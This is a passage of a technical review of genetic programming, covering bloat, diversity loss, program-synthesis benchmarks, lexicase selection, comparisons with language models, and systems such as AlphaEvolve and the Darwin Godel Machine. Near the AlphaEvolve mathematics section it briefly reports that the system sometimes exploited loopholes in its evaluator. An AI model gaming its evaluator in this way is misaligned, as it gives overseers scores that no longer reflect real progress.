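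A simpler penalty prefers the smaller of two programs only when their scores are equal. It never favors a lower-scoring program, but it can still block progress. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyzes a problem in which a variable earns credit only if its positive copies outnumber its negative ones by a set margin. Adding a positive copy may bring the program closer to that margin without changing its score, and the penalty then rejects the longer program. Without the penalty, the program could gain enough copies by chance to reach the margin.

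Size and depth limits, such as ECJ's 17 levels, cap the time and memory that programs use. They don't stop inactive code from building up within the limit, so a population can fill up with programs near the maximum size. If the user sets the limit too low, it rules out every solution.

*Tarpeian control*, another of Poli's methods, is named after the Tarpeian Rock in Rome, from which executioners threw criminals. In each generation, the computer gives a random share of the longer-than-average programs the worst possible score without running them. If half the programs are longer than average and the share is 30%, the computer skips 15% of its fitness evaluations, all of which would take a lot of computing time. The drawback is that the computer can reject good programs untested. In this example, a long program that would have been the best in the population has a 30% chance of leaving no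 children.

Yuan and Banzhaf say that methods for handling code growth usually give unsatisfactory or even worse performance. That seems too harsh when runs would otherwise exhaust the computer's memory, but shorter programs are clearly not always better steps toward a solution.

### Runs of up to a million generations

Bloat doesn't necessarily stop improvement. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, bacteria were still gaining beneficial mutations after more than 70,000 generations, and Langdon wanted to know whether genetic programming could also keep improving. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) describes runs that evolved formulas to fit x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. The runs used crossover alone and continued after finding a good answer. In the table, a run is successful if its best program came within 0.01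 of the target at every point.

| Population | Runs | Generations | Largest program, in millions of nodes | Improvements per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 13–15 | 389–3,583 | 9 |
| 500 | 6 | 23,937–111,582 | 202–400 | 664–5,852 | 3 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,251–1,000,000 | up to 397 | 3–2,921 | 0 |

Fitness kept improving for thousands of generations in many runs, though in smaller and smaller steps. Four of the 11 runs with the smallest population reached a million generations, but the other seven ran out of memory. In the larger populations, average program size mostly grew faster than the number of generations but more slowly than the square of that number.

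These improvements were very inefficient. Programs with millions of nodes only approximated the target, which a program of 27 nodes can compute exactly, apart from rounding. The shorter program is possible because the target equals x²(x − 1)²(x + 1)² and x ÷ x supplies the constant 1.

One of the million-generation runs made no progress after generation 19. Its best program returned about 0.077 for every input, which was close to the target at only four points. Earlier programs had matched more points, but their average error was larger, so they died out.

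In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) extended this work to programs of more than two billion instructions and a depth of 20,000. They again saw continued improvement but found that depth limited it.

There may also be a natural limit to bloat. In the multiplexer runs, Langdon suggested that growth should end once crossover damages fewer than about one program per generation, which would happen at a size of roughly

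population × number of nodes that matter.

After that, size should wander up and down at random. For a population of 50, he expected this to happen at about 25,000 nodes. In ten runs with that population, the median average size was 42,507 nodes, within a factor of two of his estimate. Some programs grew to more than a hundred million nodes, which the estimate didn't predict.

### Changes that never reach the output

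The protection that inactive code provides has a cost. If most changes can't damage a program, most changes can't improve it either.

Even a change to active code may not affect the output, because most operations lose information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so replacing one with the other changes nothing in later operations. A change deep in a tree has to pass through every operation between it and the root, and any of them may cancel it.

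Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often this happens. He used a problem from Koza's 1992 book, in which programs must produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. He did ten runs of 1,000 generations, each with 50,000 programs and no size limit. He then took one evolved tree from each run, with sizes from 771 to 131,159 nodes, and changed the value computed at each node in every test case. In one experiment he added 1 to the value, and in another he replaced it with a random whole number.

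The random replacements left 99.7% of the outputs unchanged. In the smallest tree, 7.5% of the nodes could affect the output in at least one test case, compared with about 0.12% in the largest. Adding 1 gave almost the same results as a random replacement, so the size of the change hardly mattered. The chance that a change survived fell exponentially with depth, the number of levels it had to pass through, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5). It takes roughly 14 to 23 levels to reduce the chance a hundredfold.

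If those rates held for a program at ECJ's limit of 17 levels, a change at the bottom would affect the output between 0.3% and 3% of the time. This estimate is rough because the rates come from very large trees and one set of functions. Of the changes that vanished at the same point in all 20 test cases, about a fifth vanished at a multiplication by zero. Nearly all the rest vanished at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers and returns a default value if the request is invalid.

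Selection can't favor a useful change or remove a harmful one unless the change alters the score. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, report that changes deep within software typically have no visible effect, even with many tests. This helps explain why the working code in Langdon's huge programs stayed near the root. Crossover had made millions of nodes, but selection could effectively shape only the few levels closest to the root.

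In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) evolved linear programs to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic sequence. Runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and produced programs of up to four million instructions. A run typically yielded hundreds of improvements in its later stages.

Langdon (2026) adds in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* that long, fit programs on this task are typically robust to both crossover and mutation. So replacing trees with lists of instructions doesn't remove the robustness, even though almost all the instructions just move information between registers without losing any. Information still declines over the course of a program.

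To keep programs improving, Langdon (2024) proposes systems made of many small, shallow trees, so that most code stays close to where the test measures its effect. Selection could then act on more changes, but someone would still have to design a test that gives useful credit to the separate trees.

### Loss of diversity

A run can also stall because its programs have become too similar, a problem called *premature convergence*. One good program leaves so many descendants that other approaches disappear, and crossover then mostly recombines versions of the same idea. This can happen as easily with short programs as with long ones.

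Populations converge quickly under strong selection. In one run with 500 programs, an improvement at generation 108,763 spread through the whole population in about six generations. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes experiments in which populations without mutation began to converge quickly.

Counting different programs is a poor way to detect convergence. In Langdon and Banzhaf's runs, the programs' code always remained varied, but in many generations every program in a small population had the same fitness. Counting different patterns of output over the test cases would be more informative.

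A larger population helps. Those runs succeeded nine times out of ten with 4,000 programs and never with 48, although the small populations often had more fitness evaluations. The first run with 4,000 programs used about 25 million evaluations, compared with 48 million for a million generations of 48 programs.

The island model and lexicase selection both slow convergence, but all the islands may eventually converge on the same approach. *Age layers*, which Gregory Hornby introduced in 2006, counter this by regularly adding random programs. The system groups programs by how long their ancestry has been in the population and puts the new ones in the youngest group. Programs compete only with others of similar age, so new ones have time to improve before they compete with established ones. However, every run spends some of its computing time on new programs, most of which lead to no improvement.

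*Novelty search* favors candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of their progress toward the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) on neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary fitness test rewarded ending near the exit, while novelty search rewarded ending somewhere new. In a maze with dead ends close to the exit, the fitness test produced a solution in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39.

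That maze suited novelty search unusually well because its walls limited how many new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze so that robots could wander outside it, novelty search rarely found the exit. Programs can differ in even more ways without being useful, so it matters a great deal which behaviors count as new.

Using a language model to change the programs doesn't automatically solve the diversity problem either. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies convergence in such searches.

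## What software has been evolved from scratch

Genetic programming has produced working software from random starting programs, despite bloat and stalled runs. Almost all of this software consists of single functions that a student might write in a first programming course.

### Two standard sets of problems

Researchers long tested their systems on different problems, which made results hard to compare. In *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, Helmuth and Spector (2015) collected 29 problems from an online textbook and a set of student exercises. The collection became a standard test and won an award at GECCO, a large conference on evolutionary computing (Helmuth and Spector, 2026, *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award*).

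In one of the problems, Checksum, the program must add up the numeric codes of the characters in a piece of text, take the remainder after dividing by 64, add 32 (the code for a space) and convert the result into a character. For the text "ProgSys", the codes add up to 727, the remainder is 23, and adding 32 gives 55, the code for the character 7. The program should print "Check sum is 7".

The evolutionary system gets 100 pieces of text and the correct output for each, but not this description. It has to find a program that produces those outputs. Helmuth and Spector used 1,000 programs per generation and let most runs last up to 300 generations, which allows 300,000 fitness evaluations per run. They state the budget as 5 to 60 million program evaluations because they count each test case separately.

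A run succeeds only if its program makes no errors on either the training cases or a separate set of unseen cases, usually 1,000 or 2,000. On the problem of checking whether one word contains all the letters of another, 14 runs produced programs with perfect training scores, but all 14 programs failed on unseen words. The problem has only two possible answers, so a program can fairly easily get the training cases right with a rule that doesn't work in general.

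*PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) added 25 harder problems from coding websites and university homework. One is to find the two numbers in a list that add up to a given target. Every problem has 200 training cases, 2,000 unseen cases and a limit of 60 million program executions. Helmuth and Kelly left out any problem that their own system solved more than 60% of the time.

The initial programs were random, but the people who chose their constants already knew a lot about the answers. The primitive set for the Checksum problem included the number 64, the space character and the phrase "Check sum is". The set for a problem about Scrabble scores included the value of every letter. Both papers do warn against giving the system only the instructions it will need, and the Checksum set had 136 entries.

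### Lexicase selection

Tournament selection usually compares programs by their total error. If a program handles one kind of input perfectly and fails on everything else, its total will be poor, and it may leave no children even if no other program can handle that input. Lexicase selection gives these specialists a better chance. To choose a parent, the computer does the following:

1. Put the training cases in random order.
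2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
3. Among those, keep only the programs with the lowest error on the next case, and continue in this way.
4. Stop when one program is left. If several are left after the last case, pick one at random.

The computer shuffles the cases again for each new parent. Suppose the population has four programs with these errors:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
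|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

B has the lowest total, so it would win any tournament it entered. Lexicase selection never picks it, because on each case at least one other program does better. If case 2 comes first, C wins immediately, and if case 3 comes first, D does. If case 1 comes first, A and D tie, and the next case decides between them. D wins in three of the six possible orders, C in two and A in one.

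Ignoring B could be a mistake if B is one small change away from a solution. But when the program must be perfect, one that is exactly right on some cases may be more useful than one that is slightly wrong on all of them.

Helmuth and Spector compared tournament and lexicase selection on 29 problems using PushGP, which evolves programs in the stack-based language Push. With 100 runs per problem, tournament selection solved 13 of the problems at least once, and lexicase selection solved 22. The average success rate over all 29 rose from about 9% with tournament selection to 20% with lexicase, and from 8% to 51% on a problem that involves replacing spaces with line breaks. Both methods had the same budget, so the gain came entirely from using the scores better.

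Programs evolved with lexicase selection can still fit the training cases too closely. On each of five problems, at least 20 runs found a program that passed every training case but failed on unseen ones.

A later version, down-sampled lexicase, uses a random subset of the training cases in each generation. Using a quarter of the cases allows four times as many generations with the same amount of computation. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that down-sampled lexicase solved 17 of the 25 newer problems, compared with 13 for the ordinary version.

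The PushGP runs on the newer problems used no crossover. Every child came from a mutation that inserts new instructions throughout a program and then deletes others at random. This fits the earlier evidence that crossover is often unnecessary, although these runs didn't directly compare mutation with crossover.

### Which problems evolution can solve

*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviewed 54 papers that used the 2015 problems. Grammar-guided systems and stack-based systems such as PushGP had each solved 25 of the 29 problems. Linear systems had solved seven, but only five papers had used them.

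The table gives success rates for some of the problems, combined across all kinds of system. "Best" is the highest rate in any paper. The figures could be a little too high because some papers may have counted programs that passed only the training cases.

| Task | Median success | Best | Systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 96% | 100% | All three |
| Find the smallest of four numbers | 78% | 100% | All three |
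| Change negative numbers in a list to 0 | 58% | 98% | Stack, grammar |
| Convert a mark to a letter grade | 23% | 100% | All three |
| Double every letter in a text | 1% | 87% | Stack, grammar |
| List the even squares below a number | 0% | 15% | Stack, grammar |
| Checksum | 0% | 56% | Stack, grammar |
| Translate words into pig Latin | 0% | 5% | Grammar |
| Count words by length and average the sentences | 0% | 0% | None |

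Finding the smallest of four numbers is easy because, as in the ORDER problem, partial progress raises the score. A program that compares only two of the numbers gives the right answer in some cases, and one that compares three is right more often.

Checksum gives the search much less guidance. A program that adds up the codes correctly but then misuses the total may score no better than one that never added them up. Sobania and colleagues conclude that problems are hard when they require loops, conversions between data types, or several steps that don't improve the score on their own. They wouldn't expect even an experienced programmer to work out Checksum from examples alone. That makes the best success rate of 56% impressive, although the search was given the number 64 as a hint, which a programmer normally wouldn't get.

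It is hard to say which kind of system is best. Stack-based systems usually solved the problem of checking whether one list is the reverse of another, while grammar-guided systems usually failed, but a single instruction that reverses a list would make the problem easy for both. Evolution also may not be the best search method for every problem. By 2021, the only known solutions to one of the 29 problems, finding the length of a number sequence, came from a form of hill climbing.

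Between 2015 and 2021, PushGP's best results on the older set rose from 22 problems solved to 25, and its average success rate from 23% to 42%. On the newer set, Helmuth and Kelly's first runs solved 13 of 25 problems, with an average success rate of 10%. After they removed unnecessary code, the shortest solutions had between 9 and 33 instructions. At their reported speeds, a full run of 300 generations would take roughly 8 to 64 hours, depending on the problem.

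### Comparisons with language models

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant introduced in 2021, originally ran on Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on public code. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) gave Copilot the English descriptions of both sets of problems and compared its results with those published for genetic programming. They presented the work at GECCO in 2022.

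| Problem set | Copilot | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 29 problems from 2015 | 24 | 25 (stack-based or grammar-guided) |
| 25 problems from 2021 | 15 | 17 |

The two solved about the same number of problems, but under rules that favoured genetic programming. Copilot had to solve a problem with its first suggestion or one of up to ten alternatives. Genetic programming got credit if any run in any paper had succeeded, and researchers often did 100 runs. Genetic programming solved six of the newer problems that Copilot didn't, but in fewer than 10% of runs. Copilot answered in seconds, while an evolutionary run could take days and needed a large set of examples that somebody had to prepare. The evolved programs were also often bloated and hard to read.

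Copilot had probably seen some of the problems before. When the researchers typed the first five words of a problem about coins, it completed the description and wrote a function for it. But it wasn't just repeating solutions, because when they changed several numbers and steps in the Checksum problem, it wrote a program with all the changes.

Hernandez and colleagues objected that Copilot was given a description of each task, while genetic programming had to infer the task from examples. They compared PushGP with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on the 25 newer problems. They queried GPT-4o 100 times for each problem and type of prompt, with one attempt per query, to match 100 PushGP runs.

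| System and information supplied | Solved with 200 examples | Solved with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples only | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, both | 18 | 18 |

With the same information, PushGP solved slightly more problems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was much more reliable. With both kinds of information and 200 examples, GPT-4o solved 14 problems in more than half its attempts, while PushGP did so on five. Together, PushGP and GPT-4o with both kinds of information solved 23 of the 25 problems. PushGP solved five problems that GPT-4o did not, but its lead was statistically significant on only one of them, which is about melting snow.

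Hernandez and colleagues didn't try to equalize the computing used by GPT-4o and PushGP. A query to GPT-4o takes little computing, but training the model took a lot, and PushGP starts again from random programs for every problem.

GPT-4o is no longer a good guide to what language models can do, because much stronger models have followed it. Some researchers still use the 2021 set. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it to test systems that debug their own code. Other tests now involve whole programs. *SpecFirst* (2026) uses ProgramBench, in which a language-model agent must rebuild 200 real programs, including the video processor FFmpeg and the database SQLite, from their documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent's versions are checked with almost 249,000 hidden tests in total. These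 programs are far larger than anything in the two sets that genetic programming researchers use.

### Yampolskiy's challenge

On April Fools' Day 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted a joke that Google was laying off programmers because it would evolve its software instead. Some journalists took it seriously and asked for interviews, which led him to look into why nobody was evolving software this way.

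Yampolskiy (2018) concluded in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He calls software non-trivial if an average experienced programmer, given the same problem, would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" means the search doesn't start with an existing version, although the new program may call existing libraries.

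AI Programmer is a system whose developers said it could generate complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and the code contained stray characters after the working part. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations.

Yampolskiy acknowledged that this work was an unreviewed preprint, but he called it highly representative of the field. That was unfair, because PushGP had already solved 22 of the 29 textbook problems three years earlier, and evolved circuits and controllers had met demanding engineering requirements. Still, the circuits and controllers weren't general software, and a good programmer could write most of the textbook functions in minutes. Checksum may be an exception, because a programmer given "the same problem" would have only examples to work from and might well need more than an hour. Even in that case,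 people had helped by supplying the constants.

So the claim was roughly right in 2018, and Yampolskiy considered several explanations for it. He thought it very unlikely that thousands of researchers had all implemented evolution incorrectly. If their algorithms left out something important about evolution, he said, supporters of the method had to add it and show that it worked. He also doubted that simulated environments were too simple, because computer viruses already exist on the internet, which is very complex.

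He rejected several other explanations on the grounds that human programmers face the same difficulties:

- No general method can determine whether a program will ever finish, but a time limit deals with this well enough.
- Tests can't prove that a program is correct, but people rarely prove that their own software is correct either.
- Evolved programs may satisfy the letter of a specification and miss its purpose, as human-written programs sometimes do.
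- A good fitness test for complex software may be as hard to write as the software. Yampolskiy allowed that this might be the method's "Achilles heel", but people also have to turn a specification into code.

The last of these replies is the weakest. A programmer who understands what a program is for can write fifty lines that do nothing useful until the last one is in place, but evolution needs a score that rewards some of the earlier versions. This requirement caused the difference between the AND and XOR problems and much of the difficulty of Checksum.

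Two explanations remained besides a lack of computing power. One was that small changes can't lead to complex software, because useful programs are too isolated from one another. Yampolskiy replied that animals are also solutions to problems, so the same argument would cast doubt on the standard account of how species arose. But the analogy is loose, because living things may tolerate small changes much better than programs do. In that case, evolution could work well in biology but badly on code. The other explanation was that Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete, which he considered an extraordinary claim that would require ruling out every other explanation.

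The remaining possibility was a lack of computing power. Yampolskiy compared genetic programming to neural networks, which performed poorly for decades and then improved greatly, largely because of more data and faster computers. He also estimated that biological evolution had done far more computing than any existing machine could.

Yampolskiy concludes that the problem's computational complexity prevents a solution "as currently attempted". With unlimited computing, even blind guessing would eventually find any program, so a shortage of computing is always part of why a search fails. But the severity of the shortage depends on the method. For example, lexicase selection solved nine more problems than tournament selection with no extra computing. The evidence supports Yampolskiy's claim that existing methods would need far too much computing to evolve large programs, but it doesn't show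 that every evolutionary method would.

He also believed that nobody ran evolutionary searches for as long as possible because the searches would soon stop improving. Langdon's runs of up to a million generations are a partial counterexample, though many of the later improvements were tiny.

### AutoML-Zero

The strongest challenge to Yampolskiy's claim came two years later from AutoML-Zero, a system that Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google built to evolve machine-learning algorithms. They supplied 65 basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. They divided each program into three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers, and they fixed the training loop that called these parts. They scored each program on how accurately it told two kinds of image apart.

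The programs started empty. Mutation could insert or remove an instruction, change part of one, or rewrite a whole section at random. The search found a small neural network and a way to train it using gradients, neither of which was in the primitive set. It also rediscovered several refinements researchers already used, such as averaging a model's weights over training. On unseen images, the best evolved algorithm was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a standard two-layer neural network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method.

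The search required a lot of computation. The researchers found that even for simple tasks, an accurate algorithm could be as rare as one in 10^12 candidates. Because the tasks were small, their system could test thousands of candidates per second on each processor core. At 2,000 candidates per second each, a thousand cores would need nearly six days to test 10^12.

Whether AutoML-Zero meets Yampolskiy's standard depends on what we assume the programmer knows. Someone familiar with neural networks could write a similar program in less than an hour, but someone who had to invent the idea would need far longer. Either way, the result is better than Yampolskiy's examples would suggest. The problem suited evolution well, because a slightly better learning algorithm usually gets a slightly better score.

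### Editing programs that people wrote

*Genetic improvement* starts with a working program and evolves a list of edits to it. The edits typically delete, copy or swap lines of existing code, and the score depends on the edited program's test results and often its speed. Langdon and Mark Harman applied this to Bowtie2, a program of about 50,000 lines that matches DNA fragments to a reference genome. They supplied the source code and DNA data for testing. The search found a version that was on average 70 times faster on the type of data they were interested in, and its matches were slightly better.

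The result is not trivial, since an experienced programmer might well not have achieved it in an hour. But people had written nearly all of the final program, so it was not evolved from scratch.

Others have used the same approach to fix bugs. In 2012 Claire Le Goues and colleagues tested a system called GenProg on 105 bugs in programs totalling about five million lines. For each bug, they gave GenProg the code and a set of tests, at least one of which failed because of the bug. They reported that it repaired 55 of the bugs, at an average cost of about $8 each in rented computing.

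Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues checked those repairs and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Many of the other repairs had passed the original tests despite producing the wrong output, because the scripts that ran the tests didn't check it properly. Most of the incorrect repairs amounted to deleting part of what the program did.

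## Language models as the source of program changes

GenProg picked its edits at random, and random edits to working code usually break it or do nothing useful. In language-model-guided evolution, a language model writes the edits instead. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
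2. It puts them into a prompt (the text the language model reads), along with their scores, instructions and any advice from the user.
3. The model writes an edit, usually as blocks that give some lines to find in the parent and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit, then runs and scores the new program with an evaluator that the user has written.
5. The program and its score go into the database, which determines what later prompts will contain.

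The user also supplies a complete starting program, which can be trivial, and marks the parts that may change. The database combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each, so a mediocre program can survive if it is unlike the others. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the categories may depend on properties such as program length and code complexity.

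Broken edits are much less of a problem with language models than with random crossover. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and ran each one ten more times. For the median prompt, all ten replies were programs that ran and that the evaluator accepted. The rate for all prompts is probably lower, because these had already worked once, but it is still far higher than the rate for random crossover.

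Language models also help with parts that are useless alone. Suppose a solution needs four new pieces, and a random edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of supplying any particular one. If each piece raises the score, evolution can collect them in any order and needs about 2,100 edits on average. If the score rises only when all four are in place, a single edit has to supply them all, and finding one takes around 10^12 attempts. But a language model trained on thousands of programs that contain those four pieces together might write all of them in one attempt out of ten. In Stimpson's sorting experiments, selection tended to destroy half-built loops, a problem a language model avoids by writing the whole loop at once.

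The search still needs a score that is quick to compute and that people can trust. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of AlphaEvolve's reach. Partial credit also matters. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches. An arrangement could be scored by the number of touching cylinders, but a score based on the distances between them worked better and faster.

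### From simulated robots to AlphaEvolve

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who had developed novelty search, introduced the approach with four colleagues in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They used a language model trained on code to mutate programs for simulated robots. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces recent systems that rewrite their own code back to this work.

FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind, followed in 2023. It evolved programs that built large cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line), some larger than any mathematicians had found. It also found better rules for packing items into bins, according to the history in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

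AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a larger version of the same idea. Novikov and colleagues compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
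| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The best available, with better models giving better results |

In an independent review of both systems, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found that people had successfully applied FunSearch to four mathematical problems and AlphaEvolve to thirteen, plus matrix multiplication and some practical problems at Google. He noted that FunSearch was available to researchers, but nobody outside Google could yet use or study AlphaEvolve.

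### AlphaEvolve's results

AlphaEvolve's most publicized result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Unlike earlier methods that take fewer than 49, the new one works recursively, meaning that it can multiply large matrices by treating them as small matrices of blocks. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, which take five levels of recursion, it needs 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, or about 10% fewer. The method has little practical value for real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

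AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard gradient-based search, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that the changes took 15 mutations. The score combined the lowest number of multiplications a program found with the share of its random starts that reached this number, so a program could score higher by finding the old record more reliably, before it beat the record. Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 of the matrix sizes they tried, including a reduction from 66 multiplications to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 one.

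They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them, improved it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the matched answers are probably optimal already. Some of the improvements were tiny. On one problem posed by Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record.

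The engineering results matter more to Google:

- A formula for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centers. It takes only a few lines of code.
- Rules for dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important routine 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.
- Edits to code that a compiler had already optimized sped up another routine by 32%.
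- A rewritten chip circuit dropped some unnecessary bits, though Google's other design tools caught the same waste independently.

All four improve parts of systems that people had built. Google has deployed the first two, and its measurements after deployment confirmed the gain from the first. Those measurements are better evidence than a benchmark score, although they are Google's own.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

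Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano worked with Adam Zsolt Wagner and Terence Tao to test AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and failed to match it in others.

AlphaEvolve ran in two modes. In search mode, each evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can then start a low-compute search through millions of objects. In generalizer mode, the program must solve the problem for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but the result is a pattern that mathematicians can study.

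Generalizer mode worked well on finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The goal is to make these sets as small as possible, and AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller ones than the best known in three, four and five dimensions. In three dimensions, Google's Deep Think system proved a formula for the size of one family of sets, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. The four-dimensional sets were close to published constructions, though nobody had given AlphaEvolve the relevant paper.

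AlphaEvolve did less well on Nikodym sets, a related type that should also be small. In two dimensions, when the number of elements q in the field is a perfect square, mathematicians knew how to build a set of about q² − q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve's sets left out only a number of points proportional to q log q. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000. The researchers then told AlphaEvolve that a set of q² − q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how to build one. It immediately began to find much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result.

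In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising but very complicated Nikodym set. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and got a set better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best.

Georgiev and colleagues found that subject experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. The researchers think AlphaEvolve is good at problems that need the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It also sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator.

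Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but that figure may understate the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

### Counting programs and counting costs

The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed ShinkaEvolve, the Humies finalist that packed 26 circles after trying only about 150 programs. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (*ShinkaEvolve*, 2025) scored each packing in a unit square by the sum of the circles' radii. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358, and ShinkaEvolve slightly beat that. On other tasks, ShinkaEvolve ran for 75 generations to design a procedure for answering mathematics competition questions, 50 for each programming contest problem and 30 to improve part of the training of a language model.

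Part of its method is to favor parents that have had few children. The chance of choosing a program is proportional to

s / (1 + N),

where N is the number of children it has already had and s rises from 0 to 1 as its score goes from far below the median to far above it. A program with a median score (s = 0.5) and no children is therefore twice as likely to be chosen as a top program (s close to 1) with three. ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with those in the database and can reject a near-copy before spending any time on scoring it.

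These counts are far below those of earlier searches:

| Search | Candidate programs |
|---|---|
| Koza's group, 23 successful runs | 32.8 million per run on average |
| PushGP on the 2015 textbook problems | Up to 300,000 per run |
| FunSearch | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands |
| ShinkaEvolve on circle packing | 150 |

These counts come from different problems, and they don't measure how much computing each program takes. ShinkaEvolve's best circle-packing program, for example, is itself an optimizer that tries many arrangements. Koza's average successful run used about 5,400 processor-hours. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to score one program, so scoring 1,000 programs this way would take 100,000 hours, on processors much faster than Koza's.

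Training the language model also takes computing. Google has not published a figure for the Gemini 2.0 models that AlphaEvolve used, but Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. At one operation per cycle, that is about 44 million times the computing in Koza's longest run. Only part of the training should be attributed to any one search, since the same model does millions of other jobs. But a count of 150 programs leaves out the training entirely, even though the training is the reason 150 can be enough.

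A search can cost very little if the user already has access to a trained model. Georgiev and colleagues spent a few dollars calling a cheap model many times and beat the published bound on one inequality. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each word cost 15 to 30 times less. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

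### Agents that edit themselves

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies evolution to coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, edit and test software. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. The newer system tests changes instead of proving that they will help.

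The search starts with one simple agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive and has that agent modify its own code. If the new version can still edit software, it joins the archive with its benchmark score, even if that score is lower than its parent's. The search changes only the code around the language model, such as the agent's editing tools and the way it reviews its own attempts.

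Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per round.

The gains are large, but the starting agent was deliberately basic, so much of the improvement may have come from adding features that human-designed agents already had. The agent can modify itself, but it can't edit the fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

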